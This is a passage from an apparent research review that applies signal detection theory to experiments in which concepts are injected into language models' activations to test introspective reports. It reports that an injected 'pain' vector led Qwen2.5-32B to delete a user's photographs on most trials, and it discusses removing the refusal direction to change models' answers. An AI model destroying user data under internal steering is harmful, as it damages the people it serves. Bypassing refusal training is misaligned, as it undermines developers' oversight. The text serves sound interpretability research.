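The injection was strong enough to change the model's behavior. In a separate task, Qwen2.5-32B could press a button that deletes a user's photographs or one that turns on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs on 80% of trials with the pain vector and 29% with the sadness vector. Probes also distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model's report begins.

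In another version, the vector stayed active during the question and the answer. At a moderate strength, where the vector was about 0.6 times as long as a typical activation, the models named pain on at most 1.9% of trials. At a strength of 1.5, Llama named pain on 37.8% of trials, but it also answered "pain" on 38.3% of trials when it judged the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else under the same injection. The injection had changed Llama's judgments of emotion in general, so the 37.8% is not good evidence of a successful report.

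For the smaller models, Ferrara also measured the probabilities of eleven possible answers. If a vector carries its own content into the report, the matching answer should gain more probability than the others. By chance, it would gain the most on about 9% of tasks. At the highest strength in Qwen2.5-7B, the answers for joy, calm, the ocean and music gained the most on 15% to 55% of tasks, and their average gain exceeded that of the other content answers. Pain and sadness never met both conditions, and neither did any state in Llama at that strength. The probabilities therefore showed traces of some concepts that the written reports missed.

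In the pain study, Qwen2.5-32B gave only written reports. Without the adapter, it said in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed. Its probabilities may still contain a hidden signal, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found one in a closely related model that also usually answers no.

The controls in this study, trained on pain, sadness and fear, named these states correctly on new tasks. But when Ferrara trained on one set of directions and tested on another, Qwen2.5-7B named the new directions correctly on at most 6% of trials under the wording used in training, and it reported sadness as pain every time. OWMI's fine-tuned copy generalized to new directions, but it only had to report that something had changed. A trained positive control therefore validates an experiment only for the kind of report the control learned to give.

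### Numeric self-reports

When a model gives a rating instead of a yes or no, the written answer hides information in the same way. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked models to rate states such as happiness or interest from 0 to 9 during ordinary conversations, mostly without any injection. The most likely digit was nearly always the same, so he computed an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

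expected rating = Σ i·P(i)

If a model assigns probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% to the ratings 6, 7 and 8, the expected rating is 7.2. Swapping the 10% and the 30% lowers the expected rating to 6.8, but the most likely rating is still 7.

He compared these ratings with the output of a probe for the same state, applying the probe to the part of the conversation before the rating question. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the rank correlations were between 0.40 and 0.76. Injecting the probe's direction also moved the ratings the expected way, so the ratings depend at least partly on the internal state.

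The conclusions are much more cautious in a revised version of the study, which included models of up to 27 billion parameters. Martorell found that asking the question changes the model's state, and that the rating mostly follows the state after the question. The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. In six of seven Llama and Gemma models, the rating for a state was on average more strongly associated with the probe for some other state than with the probe for that state. A model's rating of itself was associated with its rating of the user almost as strongly as with its rating of "the assistant".

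An injection experiment can use the same method by asking the model to rate from 0 to 9 how sure it is that someone injected a thought. The expected rating then replaces Δ in the ROC curve. Martorell's results suggest two controls, which are asking the model to rate something unrelated under the same injection and asking it for the same rating about another participant in the conversation. If the control ratings separate injection trials from catch trials as well as the original rating does, the AUROC is not evidence that the model has detected anything within itself.

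## Separating evidence from willingness to report

A listener says yes more often if the experimenter pays her for every hit, although her hearing stays the same. To test signal detection theory, psychologists pay for hits, charge for false alarms, or tell the listener how often to expect a tone. In human studies, these manipulations greatly change the criterion c but leave the sensitivity d′ nearly unchanged.

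The theory also predicts how far an ideal listener should move. If tones occur on a share p of trials and both kinds of error cost the same, her best criterion is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

For a listener with a d′ of 1, the best c is 0 when tones occur on half the trials, which gives 69% hits and 31% false alarms. When tones occur on 20% of trials, the best c is 1.39, which gives 19% hits and 3% false alarms. Both rates fall, but d′ is still 1. If hits and false alarms move in opposite directions, sensitivity must have changed.

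### Stated base rates in judgments of text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran this test on language models without injections. Six open base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI.

Over 72 comparisons, raising the stated share moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. In 28 of them d′ changed reliably, but in no consistent direction. In 24, the criterion didn't move because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ in three. The theory therefore describes these judgments fairly well, though not exactly.

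Laubrock computed d′ from the AUROC of the logit differences, so a sentence in the prompt that shifts every difference by the same amount can't change d′. Injection experiments need this approach too, because most chat models almost never answer yes on a catch trial.

The size of the shift was hard to predict. Going from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal observer's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' logit differences rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Wording also affected the size of the rise, which shrank from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the human share first. An experimenter who writes "50% of trials" into a prompt can't assume the model will weigh the number correctly.

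### Seven prompts for the same injection

One of the seven prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* resembles a base-rate manipulation because it puts the share of trials with injections at 20% instead of 50%. It also tells the model to be conservative. The lower base rate alone would reduce an ideal observer's log-odds by ln 4, or 1.39. If every trial shifted by that amount, a hit rate of 38% would fall to 13%. With this prompt, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at a moderate rate, without false alarms.

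This is reassuring, but it doesn't test whether the prompt moved only the criterion. The standard prompt also produced no false alarms, so the two values of d′ can't be compared. The prompt changes both the stated share and the instruction. A cleaner design would use two prompts that differ only in the stated share, such as 20% and 80%, and record the logit difference on every trial.

Another prompt, which resembles a payoff manipulation, promises the model a reward for detecting an injection but threatens a penalty for mentioning any concept. The detection rate stayed moderate and there were no false alarms, which counts against Lindsey's worry that a model claims detections only so that it can mention the concept. The prompt is a weak payoff manipulation because the model reads about a reward but never receives one.

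The prompt that described injections as "on the tip of your tongue" and the prompt that never mentioned them both produced more false alarms and fewer hits. A change of criterion alone would move both rates in the same direction, so these prompts clearly lowered sensitivity. The second prompt also changed the question, because a report of something unusual may not refer to an injection.

Requiring the fixed format "Detection: Yes/No" reduced reported detections in Gemma but not in Qwen. The format could have raised Gemma's threshold for reporting an injected concept, or it could have impaired detection itself.

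The dialogue format also affects both detections and false alarms. Gemma detected fewer injections, still without false alarms, when the researchers removed the chat formatting or the speakers' roles, or put the question to the "user". It began to give false alarms when the dialogue was between characters called Alice and Bob, or when the prompt asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. In such a scene, answering yes probably makes a better story, regardless of the model's activations.

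### What post-training changes

At strength 4, the chat version of Gemma3-27B detects 38.2% of injections and the base model detects 40%, but the false-alarm rate falls from 42.3% in the base model to zero in the chat version. Even if that zero came from only 100 catch trials, the true rate would be at most about 3%, so d′ rises from about zero to at least 1.6 and c from 0.2 to at least 1.1. Post-training therefore made the model better at distinguishing injection trials from catch trials and also raised its threshold for saying yes.

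*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's base models, which had fairly high false-alarm rates and no net detection. That evidence is weaker, because Lindsey counted only hits that named the concept. A base model that reports an injection on 50% of injection trials and 40% of catch trials, but names the right concept in only half of its hits, would score 25 − 40 = −15 points.

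Comparing Lindsey's helpful-only models, which were trained to avoid refusals, with production models comes closer to manipulating the criterion through training, because each helpful-only model shares its base model with a production model. Some helpful-only models gave many false alarms, but the variants of Claude Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had significantly more correct detections than false alarms. Lindsey suggests that some older production models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, which would hide an ability they have. But the helpful-only training also put less emphasis on honesty, so these variants may just make up more of their reports.

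Researchers can follow the change stage by stage in OLMo-3.1-32B because its developers released the intermediate checkpoints. After pre-training, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and then reinforcement learning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports many false alarms in the base model and after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO checkpoint was the first to show moderate detection with almost no false alarms.

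To find out which part of DPO matters, the researchers trained the supervised checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs, in several ways.

| Training | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None (supervised checkpoint) | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |

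A change of criterion can't turn a negative difference into a positive one, so DPO raised measured sensitivity. Scoring incoherent replies as noes may account for part of the negative difference before DPO, but the difference after DPO is well above zero either way. Its size in d′ is unknown because the researchers published only the differences.

The contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter more than their subject, because training on pairs from a single domain, such as mathematics or code, also produced a positive difference. But DPO doesn't fully explain the difference. It produced one of at most 4.6 points when applied to Gemma's base model, compared with 38.2 for Google's chat model.

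In another experiment, the researchers trained five finished chat models to prefer answers that affirm internal states over answers that deny them. Hits rose in most of the models, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training them to prefer emotional language raised hits but also sharply raised false alarms, and training them to prefer cautious language had no effect. So the improvement depended on what the preferred answers claimed about internal states rather than on how emotional or tentative they sounded.

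Training can raise measured sensitivity without making the injection's trace clearer, because the d′ of a model's answers covers only the evidence that reaches the answer. Laubrock used probes to separate what models represent from what reaches their answers. At the positions of the text, probes trained on a base model or its post-trained version lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average when applied to the other. At the last position, where the answer forms, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers. Training had mainly changed how the models used what they represented about the text. In that task the change usually hurt, lowering the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. The same comparison would show whether DPO strengthens the trace of an injection or only the model's use of it.

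### Removing the refusal direction

Chat models learn to deny having thoughts or feelings, and this habit may lead them to deny injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this by removing the "refusal direction" from Gemma3-27B. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and it was removed by subtracting the activations' component along it. The removal was applied on both injection and catch trials, so it is a plausible way to change the criterion.

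At strength 2, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Sensitivity as measured by d′ may not have increased, even though the difference between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points.

For the model without the refusal direction, the calculation is simple:

d′ = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.81

The altered model's criterion c is 0.55. The ordinary model's d′ depends on the number of catch trials, because the correction for zero false alarms uses that number. The researchers ran 100 injection trials per concept but do not state how many catch trials they used for the two false-alarm rates. If the altered model's 7.3% is a simple proportion, the number can't have been 100, since seven false alarms would give 7.0% and eight 8.0%. The smallest number that fits is 41, with three false alarms, but 1,000 or 5,000 would also fit. The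 table shows the ordinary model's d′ for several possible numbers.

| Catch trials, all answered no | d′ with the log-linear correction | d′ with F at its 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| 430 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 5,000 | 2.48 | 2.00 |

Sensitivity seems to have risen from 1.34 to 1.81 with 100 catch trials, stayed the same with 430, and fallen with 1,000 or more.

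The comparison depends on the ordinary model's true false-alarm rate. If removing the refusal direction changed only the criterion, that rate was 0.12%, or about one false alarm in 860 catch trials. A higher rate would mean that the removal raised sensitivity, and a lower rate would mean that it reduced sensitivity. Zero false alarms in 1,000 catch trials would be unsurprising at a rate of 0.12%, since it would happen 31% of the time. Because trials without a false alarm can only show that the rate is low, they cannot show that sensitivity rose, but about 2,600 of them would be strong evidence that it did not.

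The figure of 0.12% also assumes that the evidence varies equally on trials with and without an injection. Gemma detects some concepts much more easily than others, so the evidence probably varies more on injection trials. If the spread on those trials is 1.5 times as large, a change of criterion alone implies a false-alarm rate of only about 0.006%.

The published rates therefore don't show whether the altered model's sensitivity changed, meaning its ability to tell injection trials from catch trials. A lower criterion could explain them. This is consistent with the researchers' main interpretation that refusal training suppresses true detections, because the detections are real if the model had the evidence all along and now reports it.

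Other results in the study don't settle the matter either. About 38% of the altered model's hits named the right concept, compared with 43% of the ordinary model's. The additional hits were therefore almost as informative about the concept as the original ones, but a model can often name an injected concept even when the experimenter scripts the "yes". Removing the refusal direction from four other models also increased the difference between hits and false alarms in each of them at some settings. However, those models had only ten catch trials per layer and strength, so observing zero false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. Removing a random direction instead didn't increase the difference at most settings. The effect is therefore specific to refusal, but it could still be a change in the criterion.

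The experimenter can avoid the problem by calculating the false-alarm rate from the probabilities of the reply's first token instead of counting false alarms. The researchers did this in a different experiment, weighting the probability of each first token by how often replies that began with it claimed a detection. The catch prompts differ only in the trial number, from 1 to 10, so ten passes through each model would give both false-alarm rates, however small. The logit differences on injection and catch trials would also give an AUROC for each model.

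### Gates and evidence carriers

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also examined how Gemma produces its answer. Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. When concepts were injected at layer 37, the feed-forward block of layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output with the average output from trials without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

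The researchers divided the computation of these blocks into features, each of which responds to a recognizable kind of text. They picked out the 200 features that most strongly promote "No" over "Yes" and called them gates. The top-ranked gate responds to text that leads up to an emphatic no, as in "can't say no", and another responds to phrases such as "look no further". These are general features of negative language, and their descriptions don't mention the model's own state.

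Many of the gates are most active when there is no injection. Adding or subtracting more of a concept vector makes the top-ranked gate less active. When the researchers kept the injection but set the gates back to their activity on catch trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but gave the gates the activity they have under injection, the model reported injections on up to 25.1% of trials. Changing the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no clear effect, so the model seems to say "Yes" mainly because something has suppressed its "No" response.

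A very large set of weaker features, called evidence carriers, suppresses the gate. Most lie in the layers just after the injection, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a geology feature for "granite", and others to surprised interjections. Each has little effect alone. Reducing detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting 441,000 carriers to their catch-trial activity. Resetting all the carriers connected to the top-ranked gate roughly doubled that gate's activity, which confirms that they normally suppress it.

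### Are the gates the criterion?

The activity of the gates, like that of the carriers, is better described as evidence than as the criterion. A criterion has to be the same on injection and catch trials, but the gates' activity differs between them, and that difference is how they affect the answer. Their activity is evidence with the sign reversed, since lower activity favors reporting an injection, and it combines the signals of many carriers into something closer to a single quantity. The gates' normal activity on catch trials, and how strongly they favor "No", would be part of the criterion.

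The two experiments on the gates measure how much of the evidence passes through them. If all of it did, setting the gates back would have reduced detection from 39.5% to zero, and giving catch trials the gate activity of injection trials would have raised false reports from zero to 39.5%. The observed changes were 74% and 64% as large, respectively. Most of the evidence seems to pass through the gates, but some reaches the answer by another route.

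No single gate's activity measures the evidence well. The correlation between the top-ranked gate's activity and detection was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. The evidence is also not simply a position along one direction in activation space. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors, once in each direction. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. If the evidence lay along a single direction, one of the two should have counted as evidence against an injection.

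An experimenter could test whether the gates' normal activity sets the criterion by halving the activity of all 200 gates on every trial, with or without an injection. If yes answers became more common on both kinds of trial while the AUROC stayed the same, the criterion would have moved. If the AUROC fell, halving the activity would also have damaged the evidence. The published experiments change the gates on only one kind of trial at a time, so they can't distinguish these outcomes.

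The gates also don't explain the effect of removing the refusal direction. After its removal, the top-ranked gates still followed the same pattern, and layer 45 still mattered most. The pattern was much weaker in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to create two separate influences on the answer: gates that respond to injections and a refusal habit that makes denial more likely.

### A vector that improves detection

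The same study trained a single bias vector to improve Gemma's reports. Unlike a concept vector, it is present on every trial. The training data covered 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injection and catch trials. The target answer named the concept on injection trials and denied an injection on catch trials. On 100 new concepts, the best version raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms.

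Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the model's hit rate must have started at 25.3% or lower and ended at 74.7% or higher. The researchers don't state how many catch trials they used in this test, but even with only 100, the final d′ would be at least 2.5. If the bias vector had changed only the criterion, the ordinary model's false-alarm rate would have been below about 15 in a million. With normally distributed noise, combining so few false alarms with a hit rate of 10% or 20% would require extraordinary sensitivity. The bias vector's effect is therefore better evidence of increased sensitivity than the effect of removing the refusal direction.

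It isn't conclusive, because a model that reads a nearly identical prompt on every catch trial has much less noise than the listener. A rate of 15 in a million corresponds to a logit difference of about −11, which a language model could easily have. If the ordinary Gemma starts that low on catch trials, a constant push toward yes could produce many hits and still almost no false alarms. There are signs of such a push, since the vector promotes the word "yes" in the middle layers and suppresses the top-ranked gate. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly makes the model's reports more assertive and doesn't add a new mechanism. As with refusal, measuring the logit difference on ordinary catch trials would show how much of the gain a change of criterion could explain.

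The vector that made Gemma report far more injected thoughts also raised its criterion for saying that text had been inserted. In another test with 1,900 examples, the model had to say whether it had written an earlier reply or someone else had inserted it. With the vector, it disowned 16.1% of the inserted replies, down from 36.3%, and 3.1% of its own, down from 5.6%. These rates imply that d′ fell from 1.24 to 0.88 and c rose from 0.97 to 1.43. A criterion measured with one question therefore may not hold for another.

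## Testing what the model has detected

If a model says yes after an injection of "bread", its answer doesn't show what it reacted to. It may have registered something about bread, or only that its activations were unusual. It may also be responding to a side effect of the injection, such as a less certain answer or a prompt that now seems to mention bread.

These possibilities predict different results. If any disturbance is enough to produce a report, a random vector should work about as well as a concept vector. If the model is responding to a side effect, a prompt that causes the same side effect should produce the same report without an injection. If the model has detected the concept, it should often be able to name it, and its wrong guesses should be close to the right answer.

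### Random directions

The experimenter makes a norm-matched random direction by drawing each entry from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to the length of the concept vector. The new vector moves the residual stream as far as the concept vector does but has no intended meaning.

Lindsey injected random vectors whose length matched that of his concept vectors at strength 8, and the model reported an injection on 9 of 100 trials. It gave no false alarms on 100 catch trials, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about three times in a thousand. Some meaningless vectors therefore do cause reports. But the rate of reports was low even though strength 8 is four times the strength at which concept vectors worked best.

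Zou and colleagues found no response to random directions. They injected 600 of them into single candidate tokens, for 180,000 trials per model, at the layer and strength that had worked best for concepts. Qwen3-4B named a position on 3.4% of these trials and on 3.3% of clean ones. The rates were 24.9% and 30.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 4.6% and 6.7% for Gemma-3-12B. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a generic anomaly detector, which would respond to any large deviation. But the clean rates come from only 30 prompts, so Qwen's 3.3% is a single false alarm, and the experiment could easily have missed a small response to random vectors. It would have caught a large one, since the same models, using the same labels, named the correct position for 48% to 84% of concept vectors.

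*Did I See It or Think It?* gives an intermediate result from tests of six models that read both images and text. On each trial, the model reported what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random directions, with no false alarms in 151 catch trials. Gemma-3-27B reported 45% of concepts and none of 150 random directions.

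d′ can be calculated with random-direction trials in place of catch trials. With the log-linear correction, Qwen3-VL-8B has a d′ of about 3.0 for telling a concept from no injection, but only 1.6 for telling a concept from a random vector of the same relative strength. The difference of 1.4 is its d′ for telling a random vector from no injection. Reporting only the first figure overstates how well the model detects concepts, because that figure includes whatever response any disturbance would have produced.

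### Dropout and Gaussian noise

Fornasiere and colleagues found that models respond strongly to some meaningless disturbances. Besides asking models to locate a disturbed sentence, they showed them a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength at which the models could still answer simple questions, most said yes to dropout at least 66% of the time and to Gaussian noise at least 95.9% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B did less well. The models said yes far less often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general push toward yes doesn't explain the result.

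They also asked the model which of the two disturbances they had applied. Accuracy understates how well Qwen3-32B could tell them apart, because it nearly always answers "dropout". At the lowest strengths, it gave that answer on 95.8% of dropout trials and 95.6% of noise trials, for a d′ of 0.02. At the highest strengths, the rates were 99.0% and 85.5%. The average accuracy rose only from 50% to 57%, but d′ rose to 1.27.

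When the researchers renamed the disturbances "masking" and "jitter", the preference disappeared, and the model labelled up to 86.7% of noise trials correctly. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. This suggests that the model connects the disturbance with what it has learned about the words, although nobody knows how.

### Why the results disagree

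The studies used quite different disturbances:

| Study and model | Disturbance | Where | Yes or position reports | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude | Random vector, length matched to strength 8 | One layer, through the answer | 9% | 0% |
| Zou and colleagues, three models | Random vector, 3 to 6 times the activation | One layer, one token | 3% to 25% | 3% to 30% |
| *Did I See It or Think It?*, Qwen3-VL-8B | Random vector, 0.8 times the activation | One layer, answer tokens | 9% | 0% |
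| *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B | Random vector, 0.2 times the activation | One layer, answer tokens | 0% | 0.3% |
| *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma-3-27B | Random vector, 0.8 times the activation | One layer, image tokens | 46% | 0.3% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, most models | Gaussian noise at the highest usable strength | Every layer, whole sentence | At least 96% | At most 13% |

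The two Gemma-3-27B rows show that the results depend heavily on the method. The model did not report random vectors injected at the answer tokens, but it reported up to 46% of those injected at the image tokens, where they were four times as strong relative to the activations and covered 256 positions. Concept vectors made from text had no advantage over random ones at those positions. At high strength, the model reported 50% of the concept vectors and 49% of the random ones, and it never named the concept.

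Fornasiere and colleagues spread their disturbance most widely, altering the output of the attention heads and the feed-forward block in every layer, for every token of a sentence. In a model with 64 layers, this means applying noise 1,920 times to a 15-token sentence, whereas Zou and colleagues added one vector to one token. The number of alterations can't fully explain the models' accuracy, though, because localization was slightly better when Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed only the first third of the layers, and most models still reached 90% with three-token sentences.

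Giving two vectors the same length also doesn't give them the same effect. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 0.014, so the random vector contributes almost nothing along the directions that a model's attention heads read. Zou and colleagues found evidence that alignment matters for concepts too, by comparing concepts that the models localized well with concepts they localized badly. In the attention heads that control whether the model reports a position, the main change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-localized concepts, but the heads' response to it was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger, mostly because the change was better aligned with the directions the heads read. A random direction is probably an extreme case of bad alignment.

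The choice of settings also favors concept vectors. Researchers usually pick the layer and strength at which concept vectors do best, and test random vectors there. Zou and colleagues also screened their concepts, but not their random directions, for accurate localization. It would be fairer to test both kinds of vector across the full range of strengths and report the ratio of their thresholds. If random vectors needed five times the length to reach a d′ of 1, readers would know that the model can detect a disturbance that carries no concept, but detects concepts more easily.

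Together, these experiments rule out a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance. They are compatible with a detector that responds to many kinds of anomaly but is far more sensitive to disturbances in some directions than in others.

### Uncertainty as a cue

If an injection shrinks the logit difference between yes and no, as the forum study of 14 open models often found, the answer can change without the model registering anything unusual. Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is, in bits:

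H = −Σ p·log₂(p)

If a model gives "No" a probability of 99% and "Yes" 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If an injection changes these to 80% and 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and the model says yes twenty times as often. The experimenter would record more hits, even if the injection had only made the model less confident in its answer.

On this account, anything that makes the model equally uncertain should produce yes answers equally often. An experimenter could test this with catch trials that contain ambiguous or slightly garbled text, chosen so that the model's answers to unrelated questions have the same entropy as they do under injection. If injections still produce more reports of a thought, uncertainty alone can't be the cue. The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues already fit simple shrinkage badly, but nobody has published a test with matched entropy.

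### Mistaking text for an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that "someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" are either both true or both false on every one of Lindsey's trials, so a model could answer correctly by tracking either one.

They separated the two with a "gaslight" condition. They inserted text such as "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." just before the description of the experiment. This pushes the model toward a concept through the prompt, without directly editing its activations. They then offered the model either two answers (an injected thought or nothing) or three, with manipulation of the text as the third.

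With two answers to choose from, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of hits, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. With three answers, Llama performed near chance and chose "activations" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern with two answers and also failed with three.

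The two-answer result is weaker evidence than it seems. A researcher who tells a model that it is obsessed with bread has, in a sense, put a thought into its mind, and "nothing" isn't clearly the better of the two answers. The three-answer test is fairer because it offers a correct label for every trial. Near-chance accuracy there still doesn't prove that the model can't tell text from injections, since a preference for one label can hide sensitivity, as it did with dropout and noise. Suppose a model gives these answers on 100 trials of each kind:

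| What the researcher did | "Nothing" | "Text" | "Activations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Inserted text about a concept | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Injected the concept | 10 | 5 | 85 |

In this invented example, the model labels only 15% of the text trials correctly. But among the trials it labels with a source, the label is "activations" for 85 of 90 injections and 75 of 90 texts, which gives a d′ of 0.63 for telling injections from texts. An experimenter who has the probabilities of the three labels can measure this ability directly by comparing the scores for "activations" and "text" on both kinds of trial.

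Singh and colleagues argue that reports of an injection, as tested so far, are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, but success in the three-answer test would not have convinced them that the models introspect either. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is too long could detect injections reliably, and few people would say that the rule monitors its own states.

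Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar confusion about the kind of intervention. In some prompts, they falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights toward a concept. With the explanatory document, balanced accuracy was 84% under this false description and 70% under the true one. So a yes in their experiment doesn't mean that the model recognized a change to its activations in particular.

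In other tasks, models do distinguish injections from text. Lindsey injected a concept into the same tokens as an ordinary sentence, and all his models could repeat the sentence and report the injected "thought" at rates well above chance. But the sentence was unrelated to the concept, so the models didn't have to decide where a single idea had come from. Another of his experiments did require that decision. He scripted an out-of-place "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The injection had clearly influenced the model, but the model mistook it for its own earlier intention.

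### Mistaking an injection for something seen

Images allow a more direct test of whether models confuse injections with input, because the experimenter knows what the picture shows. *Did I See It or Think It?* borrows "reality monitoring" from psychology, where the term means telling perceived things from imagined ones.

With a plain gray image, Gemma-3-27B never reported the injected concept as something visible at a relative strength of 0.1, but did so on 23% of trials at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. A stronger injection can therefore make the model report the concept as something it sees, as well as make a thought easier to report. The researchers also made concept vectors from the model's activations on images and injected them at the image tokens. Gemma then reported the object as visible on 47% of trials and never reported an injection. A yes-or-no score would count all of these visible reports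 as misses, although they included the concept.

Gemma also mistook pictures for injected thoughts. With one paraphrased prompt, it reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures shown without any injection. The thoughts it named were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. When a concept was injected, adding an unrelated picture lowered the detection rate from 45% to 15% and the rate of correct naming from 35% to 3%.

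Asking about the injection before asking about the picture lowered correct naming from 35% to zero. The researchers then added a direction that separates states leading to yes from states leading to no, and correct naming rose to 39%, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The model evidently had the information but didn't report it. With a prompt closer to Lindsey's, the same direction raised yes answers to 39%, but correct naming stayed at 3%, and on 49% of trials the model still described the concept as something it saw. Changing the criterion didn't improve naming here because the model had assigned the concept to the wrong source. Experimenters can distinguish these two kinds of miss only if they record where else in the reply the concept appears.

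### Detection and identification

Psychophysicists score detection and identification separately partly because the two have different chance levels. When a listener chooses among nine pitches, guessing gives 11% correct. When a model names a concept freely, chance depends on the words it tends to produce. For example, a model that always answers "apple" is correct whenever the experimenter injects that concept. Scoring the model's answers against shuffled targets gives the fairest estimate of chance, which was 0% for Gemma-3-27B.

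Neuroscience offers the closest precedent for a stimulus that bypasses the senses. Murphey and Maunsell (2007), in *Behavioral detection of electrical microstimulation in different cortical visual areas*, trained two monkeys to indicate in which of two intervals a weak current had passed through their visual cortex. They found a reliable threshold at every site they tested, and thresholds differed little across five visual areas. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond to weak currents and then made single neurons fire. The rats' response rate was on average about 5 percentage points higher than on catch trials. Other researchers have trained mice to report light that activates genetically altered neurons. All these animals learned from many rewarded trials, whereas a chat model has no practice before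 its first injection. The animals' choices show that they detected the stimulation, but not what it was like. People can describe what they perceive, and they usually see spots or flashes of light when their early visual cortex is stimulated. A person may therefore detect the current clearly without perceiving a recognizable object.

Comparing the two scores can also test a theory of detection. Suppose a model had an independent detector for each concept, answered yes when any detector passed the criterion, and named the concept with the strongest signal. It could name a wrong concept only if the detector for a concept other than the injected one passed the criterion. On a catch trial, that would be a false alarm. Wrong names should therefore be no more common than false alarms.

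Qwen3-235B violates this prediction. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, it detected 53.9% of injections at layer 30, but its rate of correct naming did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. So on at least 40% of coherent trials at layer 30, it reported an injection but named the wrong concept or none. Its false-alarm rate was at most about 10%. Most of its detections must come from something other than a set of independent concept detectors.

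### The case for content-agnostic detection

Lederman and Mahowald use four experiments to argue that models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people often explain their own behavior with plausible guesses.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 (74.8%) of those guesses were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. In Qwen, this looks like a default answer, because the model gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. That explanation works less well for Llama, which gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% on the same request. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, which suggests that it defaults to typical words. These averages can't show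 whether each wrong guess is related to the concept injected on that trial. An experimenter could test this by comparing the similarity between wrong guesses and their injected concepts with the similarity after shuffling the injected concepts.

In the priming experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject. Qwen's detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points, from 22.7% to 34.1%, while its correct naming rate rose by up to 17.7 points, from 6.1% to 23.8%. Because the two rates start at different levels, z units are a better scale for comparing the gains. In z units, detection rose by 0.34 and naming by 0.83, a proportionally larger difference than in percentage points. Llama's largest gains were 0.22 for detection and 0.46 for naming.

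This shows that priming can help naming more than detection, but a single mechanism could explain the result. The prime puts the correct answer in the text, so it would help a model that has only weak evidence about the concept and must choose among thousands of words. A useful control would prime one concept and inject another. If the model then names the primed concept, its higher score in the original experiment came from reading the text.

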